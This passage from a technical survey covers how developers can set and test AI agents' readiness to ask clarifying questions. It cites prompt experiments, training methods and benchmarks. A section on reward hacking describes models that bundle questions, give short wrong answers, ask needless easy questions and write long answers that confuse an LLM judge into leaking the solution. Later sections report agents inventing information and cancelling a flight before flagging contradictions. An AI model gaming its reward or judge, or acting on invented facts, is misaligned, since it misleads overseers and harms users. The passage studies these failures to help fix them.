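| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

With a hint that is right 80 percent of the time, the first two models would usually act and the last four would usually hand over. Model size did not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model was about 25 points more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was 38 points less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

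The single number is only a rough summary. Every model handed over less often as the hint's accuracy rose, but for several models the rate did not fall steadily. A threshold above 100 percent means the fitted line predicts handovers more than half the time even when the hint is always right.

These models are now old, so the particular numbers matter less than the spread between them. The instruction "ask a little less" would make Llama 3.3 70B more useful but GPT-5-mini more reckless. A developer who changes a product's model therefore has to set the wording of each eagerness level again.

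The researchers also ran the trials without the hint and used how often each model handed over to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66 percent of 304 combinations of model and condition. Average actual accuracy was between 75 and 80 percent, while the models' implied estimates ranged from 76 to 97 percent.

Overconfident models weren't necessarily quick to act. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimates of its own accuracy but also had one of the two highest thresholds. A prompt that makes a model suitably cautious may therefore leave its confidence as wrong as before.

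On the accident dilemmas, the six models tested handed over the decision between 68 and 98 percent of the time with a hint, and about as often without one. Even Qwen3.5-9B, which usually preferred to act, did so 68 percent of the time. The models may have handed over these decisions because questions about a person's values are for that person to answer, which would be encouraging for clarifying questions. But these were also the only cases in which people would die, so the high stakes may be the reason instead.

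### State the cost and let the model reason

To test whether a prompt could correct the threshold, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added one sentence before the second step: "Implementing a wrong answer costs 4× more than escalating." At that ratio, the right threshold is 75 percent. A decision counted as correct if the model escalated when the accuracy was below 75 percent or acted when it was above. The table shows the share of correct decisions with and without the sentence, and with and without extra reasoning.

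| Prompt and reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost stated, reasoning off or minimal | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated, reasoning off or minimal | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| No cost stated, more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated, more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by only 1.9 points, but stating the cost and turning on reasoning together raised it by 16.8. Reasoning alone did not help. It made the model's predictions more accurate, but the model also handed over less often, including in cases where it should have handed over. In the tests of REVOIR, models also asked fewer questions at higher reasoning effort. Reasoning seems to help with this decision mainly when the prompt states the cost.

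GPT-5-mini made some use of the cost even at its lowest reasoning setting, possibly because OpenAI doesn't let developers turn its reasoning off completely.

These results are weaker evidence for an eagerness setting than they appear, because the prompt tests used only one cost ratio. Both models started with a threshold about 20 points below the right one, so anything that made them more cautious would have improved their scores. A model that became more careful whenever a prompt contained the word "costs" would look just as good as one that did the arithmetic. For an eagerness setting to work, the model must behave differently when an error counts as much as two questions and when it counts as much as twenty.

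The task was also easier than an agent's normal work because the researchers explicitly asked the model, in every case, whether to act or hand over. An agent in the middle of a job first has to notice that there is a decision to make.

### Training fixed the arithmetic but not the estimate

The same researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, training it further on selected worked answers. Each answer converted the accuracy in the hint to an error rate, multiplied that by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. This is the two-cost rule with the cost of a handover set to 1.

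The training covered hotel bookings, loans and Wikipedia comments, with six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The researchers tested the model on all four main datasets with three wordings of the cost. It made the right decision every time in 11 of the 12 combinations and 98.3 percent of the time in the other. The perfect scores included those on the film ratings, which were not in its training. Because these tests covered all six ratios, they show that the model responds to the number itself, which the prompt tests do not show.

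When the researchers then removed the hint, the share of correct decisions fell to 84.7 percent on hotel bookings and 84.0 percent on loans. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent.

Even the 84 percent figure overstates the model's performance, because it includes settings where a rough estimate is enough. When an error is treated as twice as bad as a handover, the threshold is 50 percent, and when it is treated as fifty times as bad, the threshold is 98 percent. In each case, any estimate between 75 and 85 percent leads to the same decision. When an error is treated as four times as bad, the threshold is 75 percent and the estimate matters, but the model was right only 48 to 68 percent of the time.

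An agent that reads "archive the old reports" is like the model without the hint, because nobody tells it that its leading interpretation has a 70 percent chance of being right. Stating the stakes in the prompt can help the agent use its confidence better, but the confidence estimate still has to come from one of the methods described earlier, and the developer has to check it against real outcomes.

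### A prompt and a test with two costs

A developer could combine these findings in a passage such as this one, written for the archiving agent:

> Answering a question takes this user about **8 minutes**, including the interruption. A wrong move to the archive folder takes about 5 minutes to undo. A wrong move to the records store is permanent, so count it as 30 minutes lost. If a request could mean more than one thing, first look for the answer in the files. If you are still unsure, estimate the chance that your leading interpretation is wrong and multiply it by the minutes that mistake would lose. If the result is more than the time a question takes, ask. Otherwise, proceed and state your interpretation at the top of your report. This rule applies only to questions about what the user wants and does not change which actions need permission.

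Only the number in bold changes between eagerness levels. The model needs reasoning turned on, since Qwen3.5-9B hardly used the stated cost without it.

To check that the model responds, the developer runs the same tasks with the number set to 1 minute per question and then to 8, changing nothing else. If the agent is 70 percent sure of its interpretation, an answer is worth 1.5 minutes with the archive folder and 9 minutes with the records store. The agent should therefore ask in both cases when the number is 1, but only about the records store when it is 8.

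A small test might use ten incomplete requests where an error is easy to correct, ten where it is permanent, and ten complete requests, each run three times at each setting. The incomplete requests should leave real doubt, because an agent that is 99 percent sure has no reason to ask at either setting. The table gives invented results for three models. Each number is how many of 30 runs included a clarifying question.

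| Model | Easy to correct, 1 → 8 minutes | Permanent, 1 → 8 minutes | Complete, 1 → 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 → 4 | 28 → 26 | 2 → 1 |
| B | 25 → 24 | 28 → 27 | 2 → 2 |
| C | 25 → 5 | 28 → 6 | 2 → 1 |

Model A responds correctly, and Model B ignores the number. Model C asks far fewer questions, but it also stops asking before permanent moves. Its questions fell from 55 to 12, while Model A's fell from 55 to 31, so a developer who looked only at the total would think Model C responded best.

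The developer should leave any fixed rule about permanent actions out of this test and restore it afterwards. With the rule in place, Model C would keep asking about the records store, and the developer would not see that the model misuses the costs. If a model behaves like B even with reasoning turned on, rewording the passage may help. If it doesn't, the developer has to enforce the level outside the prompt, for example with a limit on questions, or train the model to follow the level.

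## Train the model to follow the setting

If a model ignores the stated penalty for asking a question, a developer can train it to take that penalty into account, using practice tasks with a simulated user. The obvious reward is a score for success minus a penalty for each question. This can teach a model when to ask, but if the penalty never changes, the model learns only one threshold.

### Why one penalty gives one threshold

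Suppose a correct archive earns 100 points, a wrong one earns 0, and each question subtracts 20. By the two-cost rule, the model scores highest if it asks whenever it is less than 80 percent sure (1 − 20/100). If training succeeds, the model uses that threshold for every user, because its input doesn't include how much each user minds questions.

The threshold can also differ from what the developer expects. *PACT* (2026), which trains robots that help people with tasks, uses this reward, where c is the penalty for a question:

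| | Question needed | Question not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks | 1 − c | −c |
| Robot proceeds | −1 | 1 |

If p is the probability that a question is needed and c is the penalty for asking, asking earns p − c on average and proceeding earns 1 − 2p. The robot should therefore ask when p is above (1 + c)/3. If c is 0.2, it should proceed when it is more than 60 percent sure that no question is needed. Even if questions are free, it only needs to be more than 67 percent sure, so no penalty for asking could make it require 90 percent. With c still at 0.2, that would require deducting 10 points for a missed question instead of 1. This calculation is worth doing before paying for the training.

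A developer can set a budget for the average number of questions and let training adjust the penalty for asking to meet it. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (Rajput and Vogelstein, 2026) did this with a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. After each batch of practice tasks, the penalty rose if the model had asked more questions than the budget allowed and fell if it had asked fewer. The table gives results on new tasks, with two training runs per budget.

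| Budget, questions per task | Questions asked | Share of code tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68.3%, 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.78, 0.72 | 76.1%, 74.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.86, 1.07 | 77.8%, 76.4% |

With a budget of 0.75, the model asked fewer questions than before training and wrote better code. Budgets above 1 brought no further gain. Some of the improvement was unrelated to asking questions, since in the runs with a budget of 1, the share of tests passed rose from 73.7 to 81.1 percent on tasks where the model asked none. Every task description was defective, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would ask needless questions about complete requests.

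The budget applies to the average number of questions per training task, and the model can exceed it later. A model trained with a budget of 0.25 asked 0.42 questions per new task, and one trained with a budget of zero still asked questions. A product that guarantees "at most one question" still needs a hard limit outside the model. Because each budget produced a separate model, a setting with three levels would need three models.

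### Show the model the cost during training

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a single model to follow many costs. They varied the penalty from one practice conversation to the next and wrote its value in the prompt, so the model could learn to connect the number with the behaviour that earned the most. Each conversation went like this:

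1. The software picks a query that may be ambiguous, such as "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?", which could mean the men's team or the women's. It picks one meaning at random and gives it to a simulated user.
2. It also picks two costs at random and shows them to the assistant. The cost of a question, α, is 0, 2 or 20. The cost of each word in the final answer, β, is 0.1, 0.7 or 5.
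3. The assistant answers directly, covers several meanings in one answer, or asks a clarifying question. It can ask only one question, and then it has to give one of the two kinds of answer.
4. The simulated user replies to any question without reciting the full meaning. At the end it takes its answer from what the assistant wrote, not from its own knowledge.
5. The software calculates the reward:

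reward = accuracy − α × questions − β × words in the final answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and measures how far the words of the user's answer match the correct one.

The assistant has four possible sequences of actions, because it can give either kind of answer with or without asking a question first. Training has to identify the best sequence for each query at each pair of costs, but a bad sequence can look good by chance. Suppose α is 20, β is 5, and the assistant has the figures for both teams.

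| What the assistant does | User means the men's team | User means the women's team | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the men's team, in one word | 95 | −5 | 45 |
| Covers both teams, in ten words | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Asks, then answers in one word | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Training on the best single conversation, the lucky guess with 95 points, would teach the assistant to guess. Berant and colleagues instead averaged the rewards over conversations and meanings, which makes asking the best choice here. Then, for each meaning, they took the best conversation in which the assistant had asked and trained the model on the assistant's side of it. If the penalty for a question were 60 points, asking would earn only 35, and the same query would become an example of an answer that covers both teams. The training data therefore pairs the same query with different actions, and only the penalties in the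 prompt explain the difference.

They ran this process three times, each time generating new conversations with the latest version of the model. The averaging mattered most on AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Without averaging, the reward on ambiguous questions after one round was −11.5 instead of 2.0. On PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables that only the assistant can see, the reward without averaging was 44.8 instead of 45.8.

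### What the model learned

The main tests used Gemma 2 9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The table shows average rewards over all nine pairs of costs. The "prompted" models received the costs, the formula and some worked examples but no extra training.

| Model | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
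| Prompted | −34.5 | −15.0 | 11.5 | 42.4 |
| Prompted to reason about the reward | −20.1 | −5.0 | 33.0 | 52.1 |
| Always answers directly | 1.3 | 26.7 | 42.4 | 56.9 |
| Always asks, then answers | −9.6 | 8.9 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| Trained only on good direct answers | 3.6 | 31.0 | 13.6 | 41.8 |
| Trained with varying costs | 6.6 | 31.4 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
| Best sequence, chosen in hindsight | 15.8 | 42.1 | 65.2 | 71.0 |

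The model trained with varying costs came first in every column, excluding the hindsight row. The prompted models did worse than one that ignored the costs and always answered directly, mainly because they wrote long answers when the cost per word was high. On AmbigQA, though, much of the improvement came from learning to answer better. The model trained only on direct answers was 3 points behind on ambiguous questions and about level on clear ones.

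When the untrained model had to ask before answering ambiguous questions, its accuracy rose by 10.5 points on PACIFIC but only 2.0 on AmbigQA, where it often didn't know the answer even after the user had explained the question. On clear questions, having to ask lowered accuracy on both sets. Part of the trained model's advantage came from how it worded its questions. For example, when a financial table had two rows with the same name in different categories, the trained model asked which category the user meant, while the prompted model asked what the user meant by "less than 100 million" and gave the wrong year.

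For an eagerness setting, the important result is how the model's behaviour changed with the cost. These are the shares of AmbigQA conversations with a question, counting ambiguous and clear queries together:

| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained with varying costs | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

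Gemini 2.5 Flash asked clarifying questions twice as often when the penalty for asking was high as when there was none. Gemini 3 Flash asked moderately less often when the penalty was high. Both Gemini models were more accurate than the trained model but scored lower on ambiguous questions (−15.4 and −19.9, against 6.6). Gemini 3 Flash covered several meanings in more than half of its answers even when each word carried a 5-point penalty. Because the newer Gemini model responded better to the penalty for asking, a developer should test current models with a prompt before deciding to train one.

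The trained model also responded to costs it had not seen in training. As α or β rose through the new values, the model's rates of asking and of covering several meanings changed smoothly and stayed between its rates at the neighbouring trained values. A product could therefore offer a slider instead of three fixed levels, as long as the slider stays within the range of costs used in training.

To check whether the model dropped the right questions, Berant and colleagues estimated the best sequence for each query when a question cost 0 and when it cost 20, then compared the change between the two with the change the model made. On AmbigQA, the model made the right change on 45 percent of the queries that called for one, and 49 percent of the changes it made were right. On PACIFIC, the figures were 62 and 58 percent. The prompted model that reasoned about the reward made the right change on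 29 percent of those queries on AmbigQA and 3 percent on PACIFIC. Training greatly improved steerability, but about half of the model's changes were still on the wrong queries or in the wrong direction. Some of these errors may be harmless, because two sequences can earn almost the same reward.

The model responded less well to β, the penalty on words. When β rose from 0.1 to 5, the model made only 9 percent of the changes it should have on AmbigQA and 14 percent on PACIFIC. Results with smaller models were also mixed. On PACIFIC, as α rose, a trained Gemma 2 2B went from asking in 35 percent of conversations to 12 percent. The rate for a trained Qwen 3 4B also fell, as it should, from 6.3 to 2.5 percent, but 6.3 percent is very low when questions carry no penalty and half the queries are ambiguous.

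### From short answers to actions

All of this evidence comes from short question answering with small models that could ask at most one question. An agent has to decide whether to ask at many points in a job, and also has to look things up. The reward also treats every wrong answer as equally bad, so the model can't learn that the risk of a permanent mistake justifies a question even when the penalty for asking is high. A model trained this way could behave like Model C in the test above, which stopped asking about permanent moves when the penalty for asking rose.

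A developer could train for this by varying the penalty for an error too, and showing both penalties in the prompt. In the archiving example, the reward could be minus the minutes lost, and 70 percent of simulated users could mean "from before this year".

| Minutes shown in the prompt | Average reward for guessing | Reward for asking | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, error 5 | −1.5 | −1 | Ask |
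| Question 8, error 5 | −1.5 | −8 | Archive |
| Question 8, error 30 | −9 | −8 | Ask |

The mix of simulated users affects how often the model learns to ask. Berant and colleagues made every meaning equally likely. If half the simulated users meant each reading and a wrong guess wasted 5 minutes, guessing would waste 2.5 minutes on average, so the model would learn to ask a two-minute question. With the 70/30 split, guessing would waste 1.5 minutes on average, so the model should archive without asking. A model trained on an even mix will therefore ask too often wherever most real users mean the same thing.

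Training on outcomes has a clear advantage over training on worked answers, the method DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used. Their worked answers taught the arithmetic but left the model to make up its confidence estimates. Outcome training rewards the model more for asking on the kinds of query where asking helps, which encourages it to distinguish them from other queries. The trained model asked in 40 percent of conversations about ambiguous AmbigQA queries and 26 percent of those about clear ones. On PACIFIC, the rates were 43 and 21 percent.

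The number in the prompt could also be a budget. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains a search agent whose prompt states how many searches it may make. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent sees its total budget of steps, software calls or tokens at the start, and the remainder after every turn. Neither budget covers questions to a user, but a developer could try the same approach with a prompt such as "you may ask two questions".

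### Train on preferences stated in words

Users are more likely to say "don't ask me anything" than to specify a penalty for each question. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to follow such preferences in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. Their method is called PPP, for productive, proactive and personalized. They trained Seed-OSS-36B on two kinds of task: finding the functions that need changing to fix a bug, and answering research questions by searching. A language model made the requests vague, cutting the average bug report from 194 words to 11.

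The reward is the sum of three parts:

- **Success:** a score for completing the task.
- **Effort:** a bonus of 0.05 if every question is easy to answer from the original request. The agent loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would send the user off to do some work, such as reading code.
- **Preference:** a bonus of 0.05 for following the user's stated preference, and a penalty for breaking it. Asking anything of a user who wants no questions loses 1 point. If the user wants at least three, each missing one loses 1 point.

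The table shows what each part contributed on the bug-finding task with vague requests. All scores are out of 100. A session counts as low-effort if every question was easy, but not if the agent gave a wrong answer without asking.

| Rewards used in training | Success | Low-effort sessions | Preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
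| Success and preference | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Success and effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training for success alone made the model worse at following preferences. Adding the other two rewards fixed this and barely reduced success. All three scores also rose on the research questions, with success going from 18.2 to 26.6. GPT-5, a stronger model at the time, matched the trained agent's success on the bugs (55.8) but followed the user's preference only 13 percent of the time.

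The agent also learned to tell vague requests from precise ones. Before training, it asked at least one question on half of the vague bug tasks. After training, it did so on all of them and rarely asked about precise requests. But the two kinds were easy to tell apart, as in *Ambig-SWE*.

Several of the training preferences resemble eagerness levels. Some users want no questions, some want at least three, some will answer only at the start, and some want the agent to try on its own first. Sun and colleagues also report that the agent follows eight preferences that weren't used in training, but these all concern the wording or format of a question, such as writing it in Italian, avoiding commas or including a joke, so the results don't show that the agent would follow a new instruction about how often to ask.

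The preference score also leaves out sessions in which the agent asked nothing, so an agent that correctly stays silent for a user who wants no questions gets no credit. The paper gives no separate result for those users. If the 100 percent question rate on vague bug tasks includes them, the agent was ignoring their preference.

Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with the agents on real bug reports. Participants rated the trained agent 3.75 overall on average, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained agent asked questions in 98 percent of sessions, and participants found the number of questions about right 79 percent of the time. It fixed barely more bugs than the original model (71 percent against 70), so its better rating probably came from how it interacted with people.

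### Reward when to ask separately from how

A score at the end of a conversation gives the model little information about what it did well. The model may have been right to ask but asked a useless question, or it may have asked a good question about something that was already clear. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* describes CIGAsk, a training method that separately rewards deciding when to ask and choosing a useful question. CIGAsk keeps the reward for the final answer, which ranges from 0 to 1, and adds two others.

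The first rewards a useful question. A copy of the model that doesn't change during training calculates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The reward is 0.3 times the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, within set limits. If the reply raises the probability from 10 to 40 percent, the reward is 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42.

The second scores the model's decision whether to ask, using human labels of which queries are ambiguous. It adds 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, subtracts 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear query, and adds nothing for answering a clear query directly.

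The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rewards added to accuracy | Accuracy | Accuracy after asking | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |
| Decision only | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
| Useful questions only | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |

When the model was rewarded only for accurate answers, it asked clarifying questions on just 9 percent of ambiguous queries. Adding a reward for useful questions barely changed that rate, because the model asked too rarely to receive the reward often. Rewarding the decision whether to ask got the model to ask more, and the reward for useful questions then made its questions more helpful.

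CIGAsk has no user setting, and changing the size of the decision reward wouldn't create one. If p is the probability that a query is ambiguous, this reward favours asking whenever p is above one third, whether the amount is 0.3 or 3, because the gains and losses scale together. In practice, amounts of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 led the model to ask about 68, 87 and 79 percent of ambiguous queries, so the amount doesn't reliably control how often the model asks. The threshold depends on the ratio between the penalties. If the penalty for a needless question were about 0.07 instead of 0.3, the decision reward would favour asking unless the model was 90 percent sure that the query was clear. A developer could vary that penalty during training and show it in the prompt, as Berant and colleagues did with α.

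With Gemma 2 9B, CIGAsk asked about 81 percent of ambiguous PACIFIC queries and 3 percent of clear ones. The model trained with varying costs asked about 43 and 21 percent, but those figures are averages over all the cost settings, including those where it was supposed to ask very little. The two tests also used different mixes of queries. For both reasons, the comparison can't show whether making a threshold adjustable reduces accuracy.

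Another way to reward questions directly is to score how many were productive and how much of the ambiguity they covered. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) combines these two measures into one reward, and gives the full reward when the model asks nothing about a clear request. The reward doesn't depend on whether a second model can use the answers. The trained model beat the untrained one on both measures on all six datasets, but each method was trained only once, so the tests don't settle which reward is best.

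### Penalise waste instead of every contact

A single penalty on every contact with the user discourages valuable contacts too. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2026) studies the trade-off between success and the burden on the user in three guessing games. In one, the agent has to work out a hidden formula by trying different inputs. The paper measures burden as the number of answers the agent submits to the user for checking. Clarifying questions about the puzzle don't count, so the results apply only indirectly to an asking threshold.

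They first tried three sizes of penalty per submission. Penalties reduced the burden but could also reduce success, and no size improved both. They then penalised a submission only if the agent had gathered no new information since the previous one. A second penalty discouraged the agent from using up its space on thinking before it had interacted enough. Before this stage, the model was trained on sample conversations in which the agent kept track of its theories and planned how to use its remaining turns.

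On the formula game, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the new method succeeded 69 percent of the time, and 21 percent of its actions were submissions. With UserRL, an earlier training method, the success rate was 53 percent, and 38 percent of actions were submissions. Removing the penalties from the new method raised its success rate slightly, to 72 percent, but the share of submissions went back up to 38 percent.

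Making the targeted penalty ten times larger had a modest effect, lowering the share of submissions from 24 to 21 percent and success from 73 to 67 percent. A similar penalty for an archiving agent could apply when it asks twice in a row without opening a file, so that well-prepared questions go unpunished.

### How a model can game each reward

A model in training learns whatever earns reward, including behaviour the developer never intended. This is called reward hacking, and each of the rewards above allows it.

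A penalty for asking questions encourages the model to bundle several into one message. Berant and colleagues counted messages that asked for clarification and penalized length only in the final answer, so a message with five questions would get the same penalty as a message with one. Their queries usually had only one ambiguity, so the model had little to gain from bundling. Rajput and Vogelstein removed this incentive by having the simulated user count every separate request for information. But grouping questions can be good for the user. With the times from the earlier example, a fair penalty would be 40 seconds for each message plus 20 seconds for each question in it.

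A penalty on length favours short answers, even wrong ones. When Berant and colleagues trained the model on which action to take but not on what to write, its reward on ambiguous AmbigQA questions after one round was 4.5 instead of 2.0. The reward alone would have looked like progress, but accuracy was 7 instead of 17.

The effort reward in PPP lets the agent collect a small bonus by asking something easy that it doesn't need to know. It also gives the agent a reason to avoid a hard question that matters, such as one the user has to check with a colleague. The penalties are still necessary. In early trials without penalties or the bonus, the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, and about half were good. With penalties, it asked 0.81, of which 90 percent were good. Adding the bonus raised the number of questions to 1.10 without making them worse. Some participants in the user study still complained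 of excessive or generic questions.

Rewarding an agent for gaining information can also reward vague questions. "Could you tell me more?" may draw a long reply that changes what the agent does next without supplying the missing detail. *InfoPO* (2026), another method that rewards information, tests for this by comparing such questions with specific ones that got replies of similar length. In CIGAsk, the simulated user keeps replies under 20 words and pushes back when a question is vague. Neither precaution stops an agent from asking for something it could have looked up. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) addresses that by penalizing questions to the user more than searches of the agent's memory.

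If a model is rewarded for deciding to ask, any question on an ambiguous query gets the reward, even a useless one. In CIGAsk, the model sometimes wrote a question and then answered it itself, or restated the query without asking anything. The method subtracts 0.3 from the reward for a malformed question. Rewarding relevant questions can also encourage the model to ask a lot of them. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a relevant question adds 0.3 to the reward and an irrelevant one subtracts 0.1. Counting only these amounts, asking increases the total reward if more than a quarter of the questions are relevant.

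Finally, the model can learn to fool the judge that scores it. In one game in the study by Yao and colleagues, the agent had to explain the hidden twist in a story, and a language model scored its explanation. Agents learned to write long answers that confused this judge into giving points or even revealing the solution. With a different model as judge, the agent trained with UserRL kept only 15 percent of the reward it had earned in training, while the agent trained with the new method kept 58 percent. Developers should therefore test a trained model with a different judge from the one used in training, and read some of the highest-scoring conversations.

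## Test the agent at each level of the setting

A developer who has written or trained the levels of an eagerness setting still has to find out whether they work. Because a count of questions can't show that, this procedure looks for over-asking and under-asking separately:

1. Choose tasks that the agent can do when the request is complete. Make a second version of each by removing a detail, as Pu and colleagues did, and keep both versions.
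2. Write down how much time a wrong guess about each detail would lose. Include some details that don't affect the result, and some gaps that the agent can notice only after it starts work.
3. Give the agent a simulated user who has the missing details and answers specific questions about them.
4. Run both versions of every task at every level, at least three times each, in the finished product, changing only the setting.
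5. Mark the agent's first result, before the user corrects anything. Record each question, what the agent had already done when it asked, and each assumption it reported.
6. For each level, calculate relevance (the share of questions that address a real gap), coverage (the share of gaps that the questions resolve), success and total cost. Compare the cost with that of an agent that never asks.
7. Repeat a small part of the test with people.

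### Hidden gaps and the Ask-F1 score

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* hides three to five "blockers" in each of 300 tasks, half of them coding problems and half requests for database queries. A blocker is a gap that the agent has to resolve to get the right result. Some are missing values, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick". Others are ambiguous requests or contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones. The benchmark includes a task only if models almost always failed without being told how to resolve its blockers and at least one model usually succeeded when told. Developers can apply the same check to their own tasks.

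Agents can find most of these blockers only after they start the task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 percent of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11 percent when it had only the request and the question tool. A test that puts every gap in the opening request would not measure how well an agent finds gaps as it works.

A language model behind the question tool compares each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one, the tool returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines relevance and coverage:

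Ask-F1 = 2 × relevance × coverage / (relevance + coverage)

Ask-F1 is low if either coverage or relevance is low. Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that resolves four of them by asking 50 questions has 80 percent coverage but 8 percent relevance, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 percent. An agent that resolves one blocker with one question and guesses at the other four has 100 percent relevance but 20 percent coverage, so its Ask-F1 is 33 percent.

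The table shows results on the database tasks, counting a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Success, all details given | Success, has to ask | Questions per task | Relevance | Coverage | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 1.0 | 55% | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 1.7 | 54% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 6.6 | 36% | 59% | 45% |
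| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 4.5 | 54% | 61% | 58% |

On the coding tasks, the same models succeeded 67 to 85 percent of the time when they were given all the details and 1 to 9 percent when they had to ask. GPT-5.5, which the team added later, had the best combined result, at 29 percent.

The drop is so large partly because one missed blocker is enough to fail a task. If an agent has an independent 61 percent chance of resolving each of four blockers, it resolves all four in about 14 percent of attempts. It succeeds at least once in three attempts about 36 percent of the time, close to the 39 percent that Opus 4.6 scored. Missed blockers can therefore account for most of Opus 4.6's failures.

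The team used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures and found that the model families failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs, and the question tool barely changed this because they seldom noticed that they were missing information. Gemini asked many broad questions on the database tasks. Claude sometimes noted that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Among the database failures in which Claude pursued the wrong goal or invented information, it did this in 9 of 20 without a question tool and 8 of 20 with one. Lowering eagerness is therefore more likely to help Claude than the GPT models.

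The team trained Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks of one kind, rewarding it for relevant questions and for the share of blockers it found. On 30 new tasks, its questions were more relevant, it found a larger share of the blockers, and it succeeded more often. Training on database queries also helped somewhat with coding, and vice versa. The reward stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show that a user could adjust how much the trained model asks.

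*HiL-Bench* lets each question resolve only one blocker, so an agent that groups three questions in a message gets credit for one. A developer who borrows this scoring should split each message into separate questions before scoring it. Every task in the benchmark is also missing information, so it can't measure how often an agent interrupts a user whose request was complete.

### Pair each incomplete task with a complete one

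*AgentAbstain* covers that case with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change to the request, the data or the tools, and the agent should complete one but stop on the other, either by refusing or by asking a question. In one pair, the first request names the sender of an email about a patient's birth details. The second leaves the sender out, although several emails could fit, and Gemini 3 Flash forwarded one of them and saved a record without asking.

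An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always stops scores zero, and one that decides at random can expect at most 25 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4. On average, models acted correctly on 81 percent of the tasks that called for action but stopped correctly on only 59 percent of those that called for stopping. The benchmark covers eight kinds of problems, including broken tools and dangerous requests. On the two closest to clarifying questions, the models got credit for an average of 51 percent of pairs with a missing detail and 39 percent of pairs with an ambiguous action.

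The models stopped about as often in tasks that involved changing files, bookings or other data (63 percent) as in those that involved only a report (62 percent). So developers can't assume that a model will stop more often by default when the stakes are higher, and should score permanent and reversible actions separately.

The test also has to check whether the agent raises a problem before it acts. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. A judge that read only the final message could have counted this as a sensible question. In another 18 percent of the runs that called for stopping, the agent held back but didn't tell the user why, which avoids the harm but leaves the user with nothing to answer.

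### Separate good judgement from a readiness to act

An eagerness setting should change how readily the agent acts without making it worse at telling complete requests from incomplete ones. *AgentAbstain* measures the two separately:

d′ = z(share of incomplete tasks where it stops) − z(share of complete tasks where it stops)

c = −½ × (the sum of the same two z values)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A higher d′ means better judgement, and a higher c means a stronger lean toward acting. If an agent stops on 84 percent of incomplete tasks and 16 percent of complete ones, its d′ is 2 and its c is 0. If higher eagerness changes those shares to 50 and 2 percent, d′ is still about 2 but c rises to about 1. A good setting should change c in this way and leave d′ about the same.

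The researchers ran a similar test on three models, comparing each model's normal behaviour with its behaviour under two added instructions. The mild one allowed the model to ask or decline if an important detail was unclear. The strong one required it to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to ask or refuse if any check failed.

| Model | Added instruction | Acted correctly | Stopped correctly | Both correct | d′ | c |
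|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 92% | 44% | 40% | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Mild | 87% | 66% | 56% | 1.72 | 0.42 |
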